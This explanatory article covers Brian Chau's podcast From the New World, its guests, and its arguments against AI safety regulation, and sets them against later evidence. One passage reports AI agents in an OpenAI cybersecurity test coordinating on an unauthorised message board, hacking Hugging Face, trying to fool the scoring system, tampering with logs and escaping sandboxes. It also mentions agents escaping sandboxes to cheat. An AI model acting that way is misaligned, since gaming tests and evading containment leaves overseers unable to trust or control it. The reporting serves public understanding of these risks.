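# The From the New World podcast: guests, interviews and recurring arguments

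## The podcast, its host and its guests

*From the New World* is an interview podcast about politics, institutions and technology. Brian Chau, a mathematician by training and a former software engineer, published it from April 2022 to June 2025, along with a Substack newsletter of the same name. From 2023 on, its guests regularly included investors, engineers, economists and policy analysts, many of whom oppose AI safety regulation, meaning laws or agency powers intended to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, such as required testing, licences or limits on release. Three claims recur in the interviews and in Chau's own writing: that AI has limits and fear of it is overblown, that new safety rules are unneeded and would do harm, and that open models in wide use serve the public better than control does.

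### Format and episode count

Chau announced the show on 27 April 2022 in a one-minute clip that called it "The Podcast About Institutions". The first interviews followed on 2 May, with the economist Robin Hanson, the physicist Steve Hsu and the political writer Richard Hanania, according to the listing in Play Podcasts' *From the New World*. Chau opens some early episodes with a short audio essay, and for a long time he liked to close by asking what in the world needs more order and what needs more chaos.

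The overview of Cactus's *From the New World* (Cactus is Chau's screen name) puts the podcast's total length at roughly 250 hours and the median episode at two hours. The interview with Perry Metzger in March 2024 lasted 20 minutes, while the one with the journalist James Pogue in September 2022 lasted more than five and a half hours.

By 16 June 2025 the feed had 118 entries, of which a little over a hundred were original interviews. The others were second uploads of the Metzger interview and of Chau's first interview with the policy analyst Dean Ball, seven repeats of older recordings labelled "classic", a long entry from May 2025 that combines several conversations from 2022 and 2023, the announcement, two season retrospectives, a holiday special and an episode from another podcast. The feed is also incomplete. In his October 2022 notes for the episode with the writer Jonathan Rauch, Chau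 pointed listeners to an episode with BJ Campbell that is not among the 118.

In June 2026, the newest episode on Deezer's *From the New World* page was a conversation about reasoning models with a guest who goes by Lumpenspace. A year without a release suggests that the show has ended, though Chau published no farewell episode.

### From institutions to AI

For most of 2022 AI was a side topic. Chau's guests talked about why governments and universities fail at things they once did well. Hanson spoke about stagnation and about prediction markets, in which people bet on future events. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, discussed talent and trust in institutions. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who forecast the course of COVID, spent three and a half hours on the pandemic, including a segment on how the Centers for Disease Control blocked testing. In November Richard Bruns discussed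 the Food and Drug Administration, where he had done cost-benefit work. Regular listeners had therefore heard many hours about regulators doing damage before anyone on the show proposed a regulator for AI. The two subjects overlapped as early as May 2022, when an interview with the analyst Samo Burja covered "regulation as vengeance" among other topics. In the notes, Chau linked a guide to the European Union's draft AI Act and a paper on the costs of European privacy rules.

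The programme turned to AI within weeks of OpenAI's release of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. The episode of 9 January 2023, "AI Revolution - Visible and Invisible", was a three-hour conversation with Samuel Hammond, then director of social policy at the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. In February Chau reposted his appearance on the technology podcast *Moment of Zen*, which opened with the question of why ChatGPT is "woke". Sam Woods, who writes about AI and creative work, was a guest in July.

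The interview with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen first aired on 11 September 2023, according to Play Podcasts; the December 2024 version is a repeat. Chau clearly thought it important, since he linked it in the notes for each of his next two guests. The notes for the Andreessen episode link to a piece from Chau's newsletter on economists versus effective altruists (EAs). Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and it funds much AI safety work.

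In February 2024 Roko Mijic, a writer from the online rationalist community, returned for an episode called "Putin Alignment". Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers and users intend. Chau's reading list for the episode was somewhat varied, including both Nora Belrose's "AI is Easy to Control" and Hammond's essay "We Need a Manhattan Project for AI Safety".

### Chau and Alliance for the Future

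Chau studied pure mathematics, graduated from the University of Waterloo in Canada and worked as a machine-learning engineer. He is the youngest Canadian to win gold at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. These details come from Ivy.fm's *Podcast appearances and mentions of brian chau*, which collects other shows' notes on him, and from his former employer's site. He has written for *Tablet* magazine and ran a newsletter called *AI Pluralism*.

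The former employer is Alliance for the Future, a Washington nonprofit that Chau and Metzger founded with others to fight AI safety regulation. Chau had a title there before it launched. In October 2023 the policy podcast *The Dynamist* introduced him as a research fellow of the Alliance. In December the host of *The Carousel* expected it to launch in January, but Chau announced it on his own show on 12 March 2024, in the short interview with Metzger, a computer scientist who chairs its board.

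Alliance for the Future's *About Us* page describes a coalition that has "banded together to oppose the escalating panic around AI". One board member, the political scientist Jon Askonas, had been on the podcast since 2022. Another, Guillaume Verdon, runs an AI hardware company and is a founder of effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that began online. Its supporters want AI and other technology developed faster and with few restraints.

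From that week the podcast also served as outreach for the group. Chau put its donation page in the notes for his 11 March episode with the broadcaster Saagar Enjeti, and his work address in the notes for most of the following month's AI interviews. In October 2024 he put another donation link next to an invitation to an "SB 1047 is Over Party". California's governor had just vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Chau was campaigning on the question he was putting to his guests, though the interviews still have some value as evidence.

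Chau most likely left Alliance for the Future between late January and late May 2025. The geneticist Razib Khan still introduced him as executive director on 29 January, and by 26 May Chau was writing about "my time in DC" as something finished. The organization now lists him under alumni, as former executive director, without saying when he left.

That remark comes from the notes to a five-hour compilation of interviews with Curtis Yarvin, the founder of the software project Urbit and author of the political blogs *Unqualified Reservations* and *Gray Mirror*. Chau wrote that he had recorded the conversations in 2022 and 2023, had taken them down while he worked in Washington, and was restoring them because listeners kept asking. At least one may have been restored earlier, because in February 2025 he linked to a "classic episode" with Yarvin on the show's own site. The removal seems connected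 to his job, but Chau did not state a reason.

Yarvin's return fits the show's last phase. After the American election of November 2024, Chau devoted much of the podcast to the new right, a loose set of nationalist and anti-liberal writers and activists, and to people who study it. Benjamin Teitelbaum discussed the fight over Donald Trump's legacy, Nathan Pinkoski discussed postliberalism, and the publisher Jonathan Keeperman, who writes as Lomez, discussed the change of regime in Washington. AI remained a regular subject. Play Podcasts lists 50 entries from 19 February 2024 to 16 June 2025, and 16 of them, including two duplicates, have AI as their main subject, judging by their titles or notes. A few more, such as Cowen's second interview, touch on AI policy.

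### The AI guests

The guests below either came on to talk about AI or work on related questions. Dates and lengths refer to each episode's first broadcast.

| Guest | Who they are | Episode |
|---|---|---|
| **Technologists and investors** | | |
| Marc Andreessen | Co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz | "The Time to Fight for AI is Now", September 2023, 1 h 56 min |
| Steve Hsu | Physicist and founder of the company SuperFocus.AI | "Solving AI Hallucination", April 2024, 54 min |
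| Beyang Liu | Co-founder of Sourcegraph, which makes tools for programmers | "Machine Learning That People Want", August 2024, 1 h 23 min |
| Martin Casado | Partner at Andreessen Horowitz | "AI's Hard Limits and Open Problems", September 2024, 48 min |
| Eugenia Kuyda | Founder of Replika, a companion chatbot | "What Do Humans Want From AI?", November 2024, 1 h 12 min |
| Anjney Midha | Partner at Andreessen Horowitz, early investor in Anthropic and Mistral | "Pivot To Algorithms", March 2025, 1 h 52 min |
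| **Economists** | | |
| Tyler Cowen | Professor at George Mason University | "No Such Thing As Talent Decline", October 2024, 1 h 11 min |
| Noah Smith | Writer of the newsletter *Noahpinion* | "The Weeb Economy", October 2024, 1 h 43 min |
| Oliver Giesecke | Stanford economist who surveys the use of AI in government | "How do Government Employees Use AI?", October 2024, 1 h 8 min |
| **Policy figures** | | |
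| Samuel Hammond | Think-tank economist | Two interviews, January and October 2023, about 3 h each |
| Jake Denton | Analyst at the conservative Heritage Foundation | "The Closing of American AI", April 2024, 1 h 9 min |
| Dean Ball | Research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market institute | "AI is Already Highly Regulated", April 2024, 47 min; "DEI Comes for AI in Texas", January 2025, 1 h 53 min |
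| Keegan McBride | Researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute | "Modernizing Governments", April 2024, 42 min |
| Todd O'Boyle | Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group | "The Abundance Coalition", November 2024, 1 h 19 min |
| Jeffrey Ding | Political scientist who studies technology and the rise of great powers | "How Can We Beat China? Build AI People Want", November 2024, 1 h 14 min |

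Smith fits least well, since both of his interviews are mostly about industry and growth. The other guests divide fairly neatly by subject. Andreessen addressed the fear of AI, Casado addressed its technical limits, and Ball and Cowen discussed regulation. The interviews with Denton, Ding and Midha are the most relevant to openness and competition. The key term there is "open-weight model", which means a model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. People on the podcast usually call these models "open source".

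Three of the six technologists work at the same firm, which invests in AI companies. Among the policy guests, Ball and Askonas have both been fellows of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, and Hammond now does his AI research there (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026). Agreement among several guests is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had separate employers and funders.

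The 2024 policy interviews were also short, each running under 80 minutes when the median episode across the whole feed is two hours. That left less time for guests to get into a disagreement with the host.

### Whether anyone defended regulation

None of the 118 entries advertises a defence of AI safety regulation in its title or notes. Mowshowitz would have been an obvious guest to make one. When Chau and Ball criticised SB 1047 on *The Dynamist* in May 2024, the programme's notes referred listeners to him for the counterargument. But he had appeared on Chau's show in August 2022, and Chau listed the topics as the pandemic, card games and institutions. Chau reran that recording in March 2023 and never listed a new one with him.

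Chau appears on the speaker list of Manifest, a forecasting festival held in Berkeley in June 2024, with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They are two of the best-known people who argue that advanced AI could kill everyone, but neither has been a guest on the podcast.

Hammond comes closest. Judging by the title of his "Manhattan Project" essay, he proposes a large public effort on safety, which differs from licences or mandatory tests. He later discussed how governments should respond to faster AI progress in *Samuel Hammond on why AI Progress is Accelerating*, a podcast episode from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about AI risk. The From the New World page for his first interview with Chau, *Samuel Hammond*, lists "artificial intelligence" among topics including religion, Georgism and Canada, but doesn't indicate his position. The page for his October 2023 interview has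 only links. He may well have defended some role for the state in over six hours of talk, but the notes don't show whether he did.

The same difficulty affects many of the other interviews, because Chau often published only a title, a line about the guest and some links in writing. A link shows that a text came up or that Chau thought it relevant, but not that the guest agreed with it, and a title may be Chau's own interpretation. A guest's view is therefore safe to report only from a recording, a transcript or something the guest wrote.

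Chau's own views are easier to document, because he has often been interviewed. Ivy.fm counts 32 episodes on 21 podcasts, but that total includes appearances by a food scientist of the same name. Jim Rutt, who interviewed him about AI in September 2023 and February 2025, publishes transcripts. In March 2024, days after the Alliance launched, Chau went on the podcast of Hanania's think tank, the Center for the Study of Partisanship and Ideology, to explain why alignment does not worry him and where he disagrees with the "doomers", the show's dismissive word for people who think AI could cause a catastrophe.

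## The argument that AI has limits and the fear of it is overblown

Chau and his guests argue against fearing AI on three grounds: adding computing power brings smaller and smaller returns, language models and the agents built on them have limits that scale will not remove, and the fear comes more from a social movement than from evidence. Chau wrote most about the returns, the investor Martin Casado about the limits, and Marc Andreessen about the movement. They made these arguments in 2023 and 2024, so by December 2026 there is a fair amount of evidence to check them against.

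### Diminishing returns

Soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, Chau predicted in *Diminishing Returns in Machine Learning Part 1* that AI progress would follow an S-curve, rising steeply and then flattening. Part 1 covers hardware, and he left algorithms and data for two later parts.

He starts with parallelization, which means doing many calculations at once. A neural network spends most of its time multiplying large grids of numbers, and few of these multiplications depend on each other, so a suitable chip can do many of them at the same time. Graphics chips are much better at this than ordinary processors, and researchers gained a several-fold speed-up just by switching to them. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, which lets programmers change a graphics chip's low-level instructions. Nvidia added a library for machine learning in 2014, and in 2016 Google announced chips designed only for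 machine learning.

Chau argues that these gains came from removing waste, which can only be done once. He compares the old arrangement to a nuclear power station that runs a giant flashlight to shine on solar panels. Removing the flashlight helps enormously. After that kind of waste is gone, an expert's instructions run only slightly faster than a junior engineer's. The tuning also has a side effect that Chau calls "the kernel curse". Engineers write fast instructions, called kernels, for the operations that existing models use, so a new kind of model starts out slow and researchers tend to stick to variations on existing ones.

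He admits his data are thin. In the hardware comparison he trusts most, the largest improvements among industrial chips came with Nvidia's P100 (2016) and V100 (2017). He doesn't expect anyone to draw a definite conclusion from that.

The last step in the argument is cost. Chau quotes an estimate from SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, that training a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns) would cost about $300 million and take about three months on 100,000 Nvidia A100 chips. A model with ten trillion parameters would cost about $30 billion and take more than two years even on a million chips. The cost rises a hundredfold because a model ten times larger also needs about ten times the training data. Chau argues that money would now replace talent as the scarce resource.

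He concluded that AI progress was slowing or close to slowing, and that economic forecasters should assume capabilities fairly near those of 2023. He put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043 below 5%. AGI here means AI that can quickly learn nearly all economically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less.

Research on scaling makes the worry precise. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's error falls roughly as C^-0.05, where C is the computing power used to train it. Multiplying C by ten therefore cuts the error by only about 11%, since 10^-0.05 is about 0.89.

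| Increase in computing power | Cut in error |
|---|---|
| 10-fold | 11% |
| 36-fold | 16% |
| 100-fold | 21% |
| 1,000,000-fold | 50% |

The hundredfold row corresponds to raising spending from $300 million to $30 billion. Paying an extra $29.7 billion to remove a fifth of the error looks like a terrible deal.

The 11% fall in error looks better once one considers that the error is an average over every word the model tries to predict. Much of it is unavoidable, since nobody can know whether a writer will choose "big" or "large". Suppose that four-fifths of the error is of this kind and the remaining fifth comes from words that depend on correct reasoning. If the whole 11% comes out of that fifth, the model makes fewer than half as many reasoning mistakes as before. On a task with 100 steps, all of which must be right, a model with a 2% chance of a mistake at each step succeeds 13% of the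 time. Cutting that chance to 0.9% raises the success rate to about 40%. The shares are invented, and real gains would not all come from one kind of word, but a small fall in average error can turn a task that a model usually fails into one that it often completes.

Better algorithms change the calculation even more. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so that each year developers need about a sixth as much computing power to reach the same level. Over two years, that 36-fold improvement would cut error by 16% with no new chips. It would also reduce the cost of the $30 billion training run to about $830 million. After three years, the run would cost about $140 million, less than half of what the smaller model cost in 2023. Chau had planned to cover algorithms in Part 2, but he already draws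 conclusions about AI progress in general at the end of Part 1, and hardware alone can't support them.

He also posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, signed Brian. One reader replied that none of the forces behind parallelization seemed to be hitting a strong barrier, and that AI programming assistants might speed up work on kernels and algorithms. The reader had also once predicted a slowdown, and had lost a lot of credibility to people who hadn't.

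The best single check is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI, the research group behind it, says the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 137 that month, and its o3 scored 147 the following April. The news site ProPakistani reported a score of 161 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Epoch put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174. A steady rise of 14 points a year from o1-mini's score would have reached about 167 by then.

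This refutes Chau's claim that progress was slowing, along with his advice to plan around the capabilities of 2023. His forecast for 2043 could still prove correct, but it needs a new argument. He was partly right about the older method. Epoch found that models without reasoning improved by only 6 points a year, so much of the faster progress came from a new technique. Chau had acknowledged that new growth in one area might offset a slowdown in another, but he thought it unlikely.

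### Limits in principle

Casado thinks current AI is the wrong kind of system to become a general worker, a more fundamental limit than a slowdown, which is a matter of time and money. The notes to his September 2024 episode, *Martin Casado*, list a segment on "The Bitter Lesson" and a roughly nine-minute one called "AI Agents Versus Information Theory", with a link on entropy bounds.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton coined the term "the bitter lesson" for a pattern in the history of AI in which general methods that exploit more computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human expertise. The pattern challenges the belief that AI has hard limits, because it suggests that a failing model can be fixed by making it bigger.

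Casado explained his reasoning at length in The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Safety Regulations*, a 2024 conversation with the host Nathan Labenz. He argues that the world is "heavy-tailed", meaning that most of the distinct situations a system can encounter are rare. Most Google searches repeat common queries, but most distinct queries are rare. He gives the example of a start-up whose chatbot answers 90% of a company's IT help requests. Password resets make up 85% of all requests, so the bot handles only five of every 15 other requests.

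He thinks language models have the same weakness. He says they do something close to kernel smoothing, a statistical method that estimates an answer by averaging over nearby examples and works well only where examples are plentiful. His slogan is "distribution in, distribution out". He grants that models can produce new things, but only within bounds that existing theory can describe. Text is also a simplification humans made to talk about the world, so a model that has mastered text hasn't necessarily learned how the world works.

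Self-driving cars are his main precedent. A Stanford team's robot car won a famous desert race in 2005, and people thought the problem was nearly solved. Two decades and about $100 billion later, he said, a self-driven ride was still more expensive than an Uber. He expects agents to go the same way, handling about 80% of tasks, mostly the easy ones. In effect, he answers the bitter lesson by arguing that computing power will run out before it solves the rare cases, because another tenfold increase will cost too much. He expects people to then redesign websites to suit agents, much as a farmer might plant strawberries in rows so that a machine can pick them.

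Labenz replied that people cope with the world without simulating it in full, so effective shortcuts must exist. He also described Evo, a model that was trained only to predict the next unit in a DNA sequence but could also indicate which genes an organism needs to survive. Casado answered that such a model has learned one domain with regular laws and probably won't solve a different problem.

In *I Called Out a16z Partner (Martin Casado) for Downplaying AI Capabilities*, the podcaster Liron Shapira objects that kernel smoothing leaves out the many nonlinear layers that make a modern network a different sort of machine. He also complains that people who call the output an average did not predict five years earlier what that average could do. The second objection seems better, because a theory of limits should let people predict some task that models will fail, and Casado's examples were mostly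 things that models already did badly in 2024.

The information theory needs more care, because the theorems are true. Claude Shannon defined entropy as a measure of how uncertain a source of messages is. If the possible messages have probabilities p, the entropy is the sum of -p log₂ p, in bits. A fair coin has one bit of entropy per toss, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47. Shannon proved that no code can record the tosses exactly in fewer bits than that on average. Entropy also sets a minimum for the error in the scaling calculation, because even a perfect model can't predict text with certainty. A related theorem, the data-processing inequality, holds that processing data can't add information about its source.

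An AI can't determine the result of a coin toss it has no evidence about. Labenz asked Casado whether an assistant in 2027 would be able to book a trip from an invitation. However intelligent the assistant is, it can't infer that its user hates early flights if nothing in its records shows this.

But entropy doesn't measure how hard it is to work out what the data imply. The axioms of arithmetic fit on a page, and a proof from them adds no information in Shannon's sense, yet mathematicians may need centuries to find it. An entropy bound therefore sets no useful limit on reasoning. It also limits agents less than a model that only predicts text, because an agent keeps collecting new data. It can run a program and read the error message, or ask the user about early flights.

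ARC-AGI-3 comes close to testing Casado's forecast. The newsletter article *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes it as a test of how efficiently agents learn unfamiliar interactive environments, and Casado expects agents to fail in unfamiliar situations. The ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that people could solve every environment at the time, while the leading models scored under 1%. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz, who was Chau's guest in 2022, quoted results in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 70.3% on the standard setup. The same month, he reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79%.

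That very fast rise on a test of novelty seriously weakens the claim that models can't go beyond their training data, but it doesn't refute it, because the test environments are small and tidy compared with an office. One detail, a little like planting the strawberries in rows, even favours Casado, because GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% when it ran on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

### Chau on alignment

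In his March 2024 interview with Hanania, according to the summary in CSPI's *The Threat of AI Regulation with Brian Chau* (2024), Chau argued that many people who write about AI risk rely on flawed analogies and know little about the underlying technology. He also said that "doomers" make people needlessly pessimistic about a technology that could do great good in software and biotechnology. The accompanying links include his essay on diminishing returns and a page on the limits of current techniques, so his confidence probably depended in part on expecting AI progress to slow, which it didn't.

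The complaint about technical knowledge fits some critics, but not those who built the field. Andreessen has acknowledged that some of the people most afraid of AI were key to inventing it. He answers that brilliant specialists have terrible judgement outside their own subject, citing the nuclear physicists who weighed in on politics. If he is right, Chau's background in computer science doesn't count for much in this debate either.

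The basic worry about alignment is that a system trained to earn a score may find ways of earning it that its developers didn't intend. This is a testable claim about engineering, and it doesn't depend on an analogy.

### The fear as a social movement

The *From the New World* notes for Andreessen's September 2023 episode link to Chau's "Economists vs EAs" and to *The True Believer* (1951), in which Eric Hoffer argued that people join mass movements largely to escape dissatisfaction with their own lives, and that the doctrine matters less than the act of joining. Andreessen had published his full argument three months earlier in "Why AI Will Save the World", an essay on the site of his firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). He defended it that summer in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*. In January 2026, a16z reissued *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin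 Casado* (2023), a podcast conversation about the essay.

The argument starts from the claim that important technologies have regularly set off moral panics, in which a possibly legitimate concern grows into hysteria. Andreessen thinks the fear of AI resembles a millenarian cult, a group that expects a sudden event to end or transform the world. He traces it to the idea of the singularity, the moment when machines surpass human intelligence. Early enthusiasts expected a utopia to follow, while the "doomers" still expect the singularity but think it will end in disaster. He says some believers are sincere, while others make a living from the alarm, as bootleggers did from Prohibition. He calls the doomers' position unscientific because they offer no hypothesis that a test could prove false.

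He also argues that AI has no drive to dominate because it didn't go through the billions of years of violent competition that gave animals theirs. In his view, AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, so it has no wants or goals. He finds it absurd that a machine could be brilliant enough to evade every control yet stupid enough to care only about making paperclips, as in a well-known thought experiment. He points out that chatbots can already reason about morality. But a system that can discuss morality won't necessarily act on it.

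Andreessen concedes the main logical problem with the social argument. He grants in his essay that a moral panic doesn't prove there is nothing to worry about, and that impugning people's motives isn't enough. He still questions those motives at length, and the same test applies to his own side. If a salary from a safety organization makes a warning suspect, then a stake in AI companies, or a job at a group like Alliance for the Future that campaigns against regulation, makes a reassurance suspect too. Ben Thompson, who writes *Stratechery* and mostly agrees with Andreessen about AI, told him at the start of their interview that he was wary of hosting investors because they tend to promote their own holdings.

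Chau's own writing also fits poorly with the idea of a cult. In From the New World's *A Brief Letter to EAs and Economists*, he says he is friends with many people in both groups. He writes that economists expect any imbalance to provoke a response that restores equilibrium, while computer scientists expect simple, self-improving software to take over its industry. He describes AI safety as the question of what happens when that industry is human labour. That is a sensible question, and people can ask it without being true believers.

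Andreessen had demanded a testable hypothesis, and Thompson asked him in turn what would change his own mind. Andreessen replied by asking whether present systems were "seizing control of their computers and declaring themselves emperor of earth," which they were not in 2023.

Events in July 2026 supported a different answer to the first half of the question. AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents, each supposedly isolated in its own sandbox, used the board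 between 7 and 13 July. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, reports that within four hours the agents had found a cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent days trying to fool the scoring system into accepting it, and tried to tamper with logs. *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, a version of METR's findings from the Argentine defence university UNDEF, reports more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 agents that joined the attack. Agents later compromised some of OpenAI's infrastructure too.

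The agents were trying to cheat on a test that was itself about hacking, so the incident is weak evidence for the risk of human extinction. But it is strong evidence against Andreessen's claim that software without an evolutionary past can't develop troublesome aims. Trying to maximise a score was enough to lead the agents past the controls meant to contain them, without any desire for conquest.

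Andreessen's conclusion that the movement has nothing testable behind it no longer holds, though his description of its funders and fervent believers may well be accurate. The Hugging Face attack is evidence against his conclusion, and so are other incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Anthropic has reported agents that escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

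## The argument that new AI safety rules are unneeded and harmful

The policy analyst Dean Ball holds roughly the view that AI agents may break out of their tests, but that new safety laws would still do more harm than good. He has worked out in more detail than Chau what the law should do instead. Chau makes the more sweeping claims that regulators stop technologies, that state laws contradict each other, and that safety rules turn into political censorship.

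### Existing law

Ball's first episode is titled "AI is Already Highly Regulated". The notes to the podcast's *Dean Ball* episode link to "How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence", his essay in the spring 2024 issue of the journal *National Affairs*. According to a summary by the Alexander Hamilton Institute, on whose board he sits, Ball argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, like the printing press or the electric motor, and that nobody can list all its uses in advance. Around 1990, for example, nobody foresaw that the internet would create work for Uber drivers. In his view, general regulation should wait because lawmakers can find weaknesses in the law only as people use AI. Meanwhile, government can help develop standards for testing models and require those standards in high-risk settings such as medicine. Ball wrote that AI was not advancing "at a rate that would justify an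 emergency response".

General laws already cover some AI. AEI's *The Best AI Law May Be One That Already Exists* cites the Justice Department's win over Meta on biased housing adverts and the Federal Trade Commission's settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over unfair algorithms. But companies don't always accept that these laws apply to them. Just Security describes an industry strategy of telling legislators that general law is enough and then arguing in court that the law wasn't designed for AI.

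General law also works mostly after the fact. To sue, a person must have suffered harm and be able to trace it to the defendant. Suppose a model causes $500 billion of damage, its developer has only $50 billion, and the victims have an even chance of proving which model was involved. The developer's expected bill is $25 billion, a twentieth of the damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it far too little reason to prevent the disaster. Kolt (2024) similarly argues that AI labs are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm they cause, while competition pushes them to build the strongest systems they can.

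Ball has since conceded much of this. In a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with a podcast about global risks, he mocked the idea that liability deals with terrorism, joking that he looked forward to suing a terrorist who caused a pandemic. He thinks AI companies have some responsibility to guard against well-understood misuse.

By then Ball had spent five months in the White House as the main staff writer of the 2025 AI Action Plan. He put the chance of superintelligence, meaning AI that is reliably better than people at every kind of thinking, at 80% or more within 20 years. He thinks it unlikely, but not impossible, that such a system would turn on humanity.

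Ball still opposes most early regulation, because he thinks early rules are hard to undo and nobody yet knows what they should cover. His example is a model that learns new skills on the job. Developers might achieve this just by giving the model a much longer memory, and governing it would then be much the same as now. Or the model might rewrite its own parameters as it works, which would create quite different risks because the model in use would no longer be the one its developer tested. Ball makes an exception for threats that are already well defined. Governments were right to prepare new encryption before quantum computers could break the old kind, and he would also act early on biosecurity and cybersecurity.

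Ball's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, replied that a government that waits for certainty may act too late, and that passing laws a little early gives everyone time to find the mistakes. Ball's own record supports Wiblin's argument. Ball opposed SB 1047, the California bill on the largest models, though only moderately by the end. About a month after the bill's final amendments, OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and Ball saw that AI would advance much faster than he had assumed. He later supported SB 53, a milder successor, which the governor signed exactly one year after vetoing SB 1047. If a well-informed sceptic can change his mind in a month but a law takes a year, waiting until the danger is clear leaves no law in place for a good part of the dangerous period.

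### The nuclear comparison

Chau warned in a March 2024 interview with Hanania that regulation could halt AI progress as it had halted progress in nuclear power, according to CSPI's summary. The warning fits the theory of institutional decay behind the podcast's older episodes, whose guests included Robin Hanson and the energy newsletter Doomberg. In *America's Growth Addiction* (2024), Chau quotes Hanson's argument that legal systems, like old software, tend to grow more complex, more interdependent and harder to change. Chau adds that as companies mature, they learn to use political power against their competitors. If both are right, even a modest AI agency would keep adding rules, and established firms would help it. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) finds a similar pattern from the printing press to ChatGPT, with wonder at an invention giving way to fear and then to brittle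 laws.

Nuclear power did stall in the United States, where utilities completed none of the reactors they ordered between 1974 and the end of the century. Safety rules were only one cause. After the 1973 oil crisis, demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected, and high interest rates made long projects very expensive. Utilities cancelled many reactors before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which led to much stricter rules. France also regulated reactor safety but still built more than 50 reactors in the same period.

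The comparison is also weak on the AI side. A reactor takes many years to build, so a rule that changes halfway through can ruin the project. AI developers release new models every few months, and their costs keep falling. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to register and inspect chip factories, large buyers and data centres. The post roughly estimates that this would raise chip prices by a few percent, while the price of a given amount of computing power falls by 30% a year. It compares the plan to the rules for controlled drugs such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies must register and be inspected, yet a month's supply costs $14. The post concedes that doctors and patients put up with a lot of paperwork and occasional shortages. It also concedes that Plan A would end the training of new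 open-weight models after 2030, so Chau's fear would come true for that part of the industry.

In 2026, the US government temporarily banned Anthropic's Claude Fable over concerns about hacking and terrorism, then allowed it back once Anthropic had promised extra safeguards. The case looks less like nuclear power, since the company had released a stronger version by November.

Hanson's point about rules that pile up deserves more weight, since one quick reversal is little evidence of what an agency would do over 30 years. *After Reconciliation*, from Chau's former employer, Alliance for the Future, compares AI to aviation safety and nuclear research as fields that need one national standard. Aviation is a more encouraging precedent, though, because it has kept growing under decades of strict federal safety rules.

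### SB 1047 and the patchwork of state laws

By a "patchwork", Chau means contradictory state laws that also bind companies in other states. He called this the most important regulatory issue of the moment in February 2025, according to The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 283*, a rough transcript that neither speaker has revised. SB 1047 was the bill that had alarmed him most. It applied to models that took more than 10^26 calculations and over $100 million to train, and to anyone who spent more than $10 million adapting one. A podcast discussion that included Ball, *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024), goes through the final version. Developers would have had to:

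- secure the model against cyberattack before training it, write a safety protocol, and be able to shut the model down promptly;
- take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm, which meant mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage, or something comparable;
- test before release whether the model could cause or "materially enable" such harm;
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026.

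The bill would have let the state's attorney general sue developers who broke these rules, and it would have legally protected employees who reported violations. It would also have set up a nine-member Board of Frontier Models and required operators of large computing clusters to check who their customers were.

Ball objected mainly that the bill was vague. He said nobody knew what "reasonable care" or "materially enabled" would mean for a technology that changes so fast. Late amendments helped somewhat. After criticism from Anthropic, Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, agreed that developers should publish their safety plans and that courts could judge their care partly by comparing those plans with other companies'. Ball thought publishing the plans was a good idea in itself.

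The state senate passed the bill 30–9 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The Dynamist reported his objection that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions". That objection concerns the standards themselves, not a conflict with other states' laws. Wiener replied that the companies now faced no binding restrictions from American policymakers.

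Tyler Cowen's second episode, titled *Tyler Cowen*, came out two days later. In its notes, Chau linked Nancy Pelosi's statement against the bill and a column he labelled "AI Safety is dead". His notes for the November episode with Todd O'Boyle link a paper on preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject.

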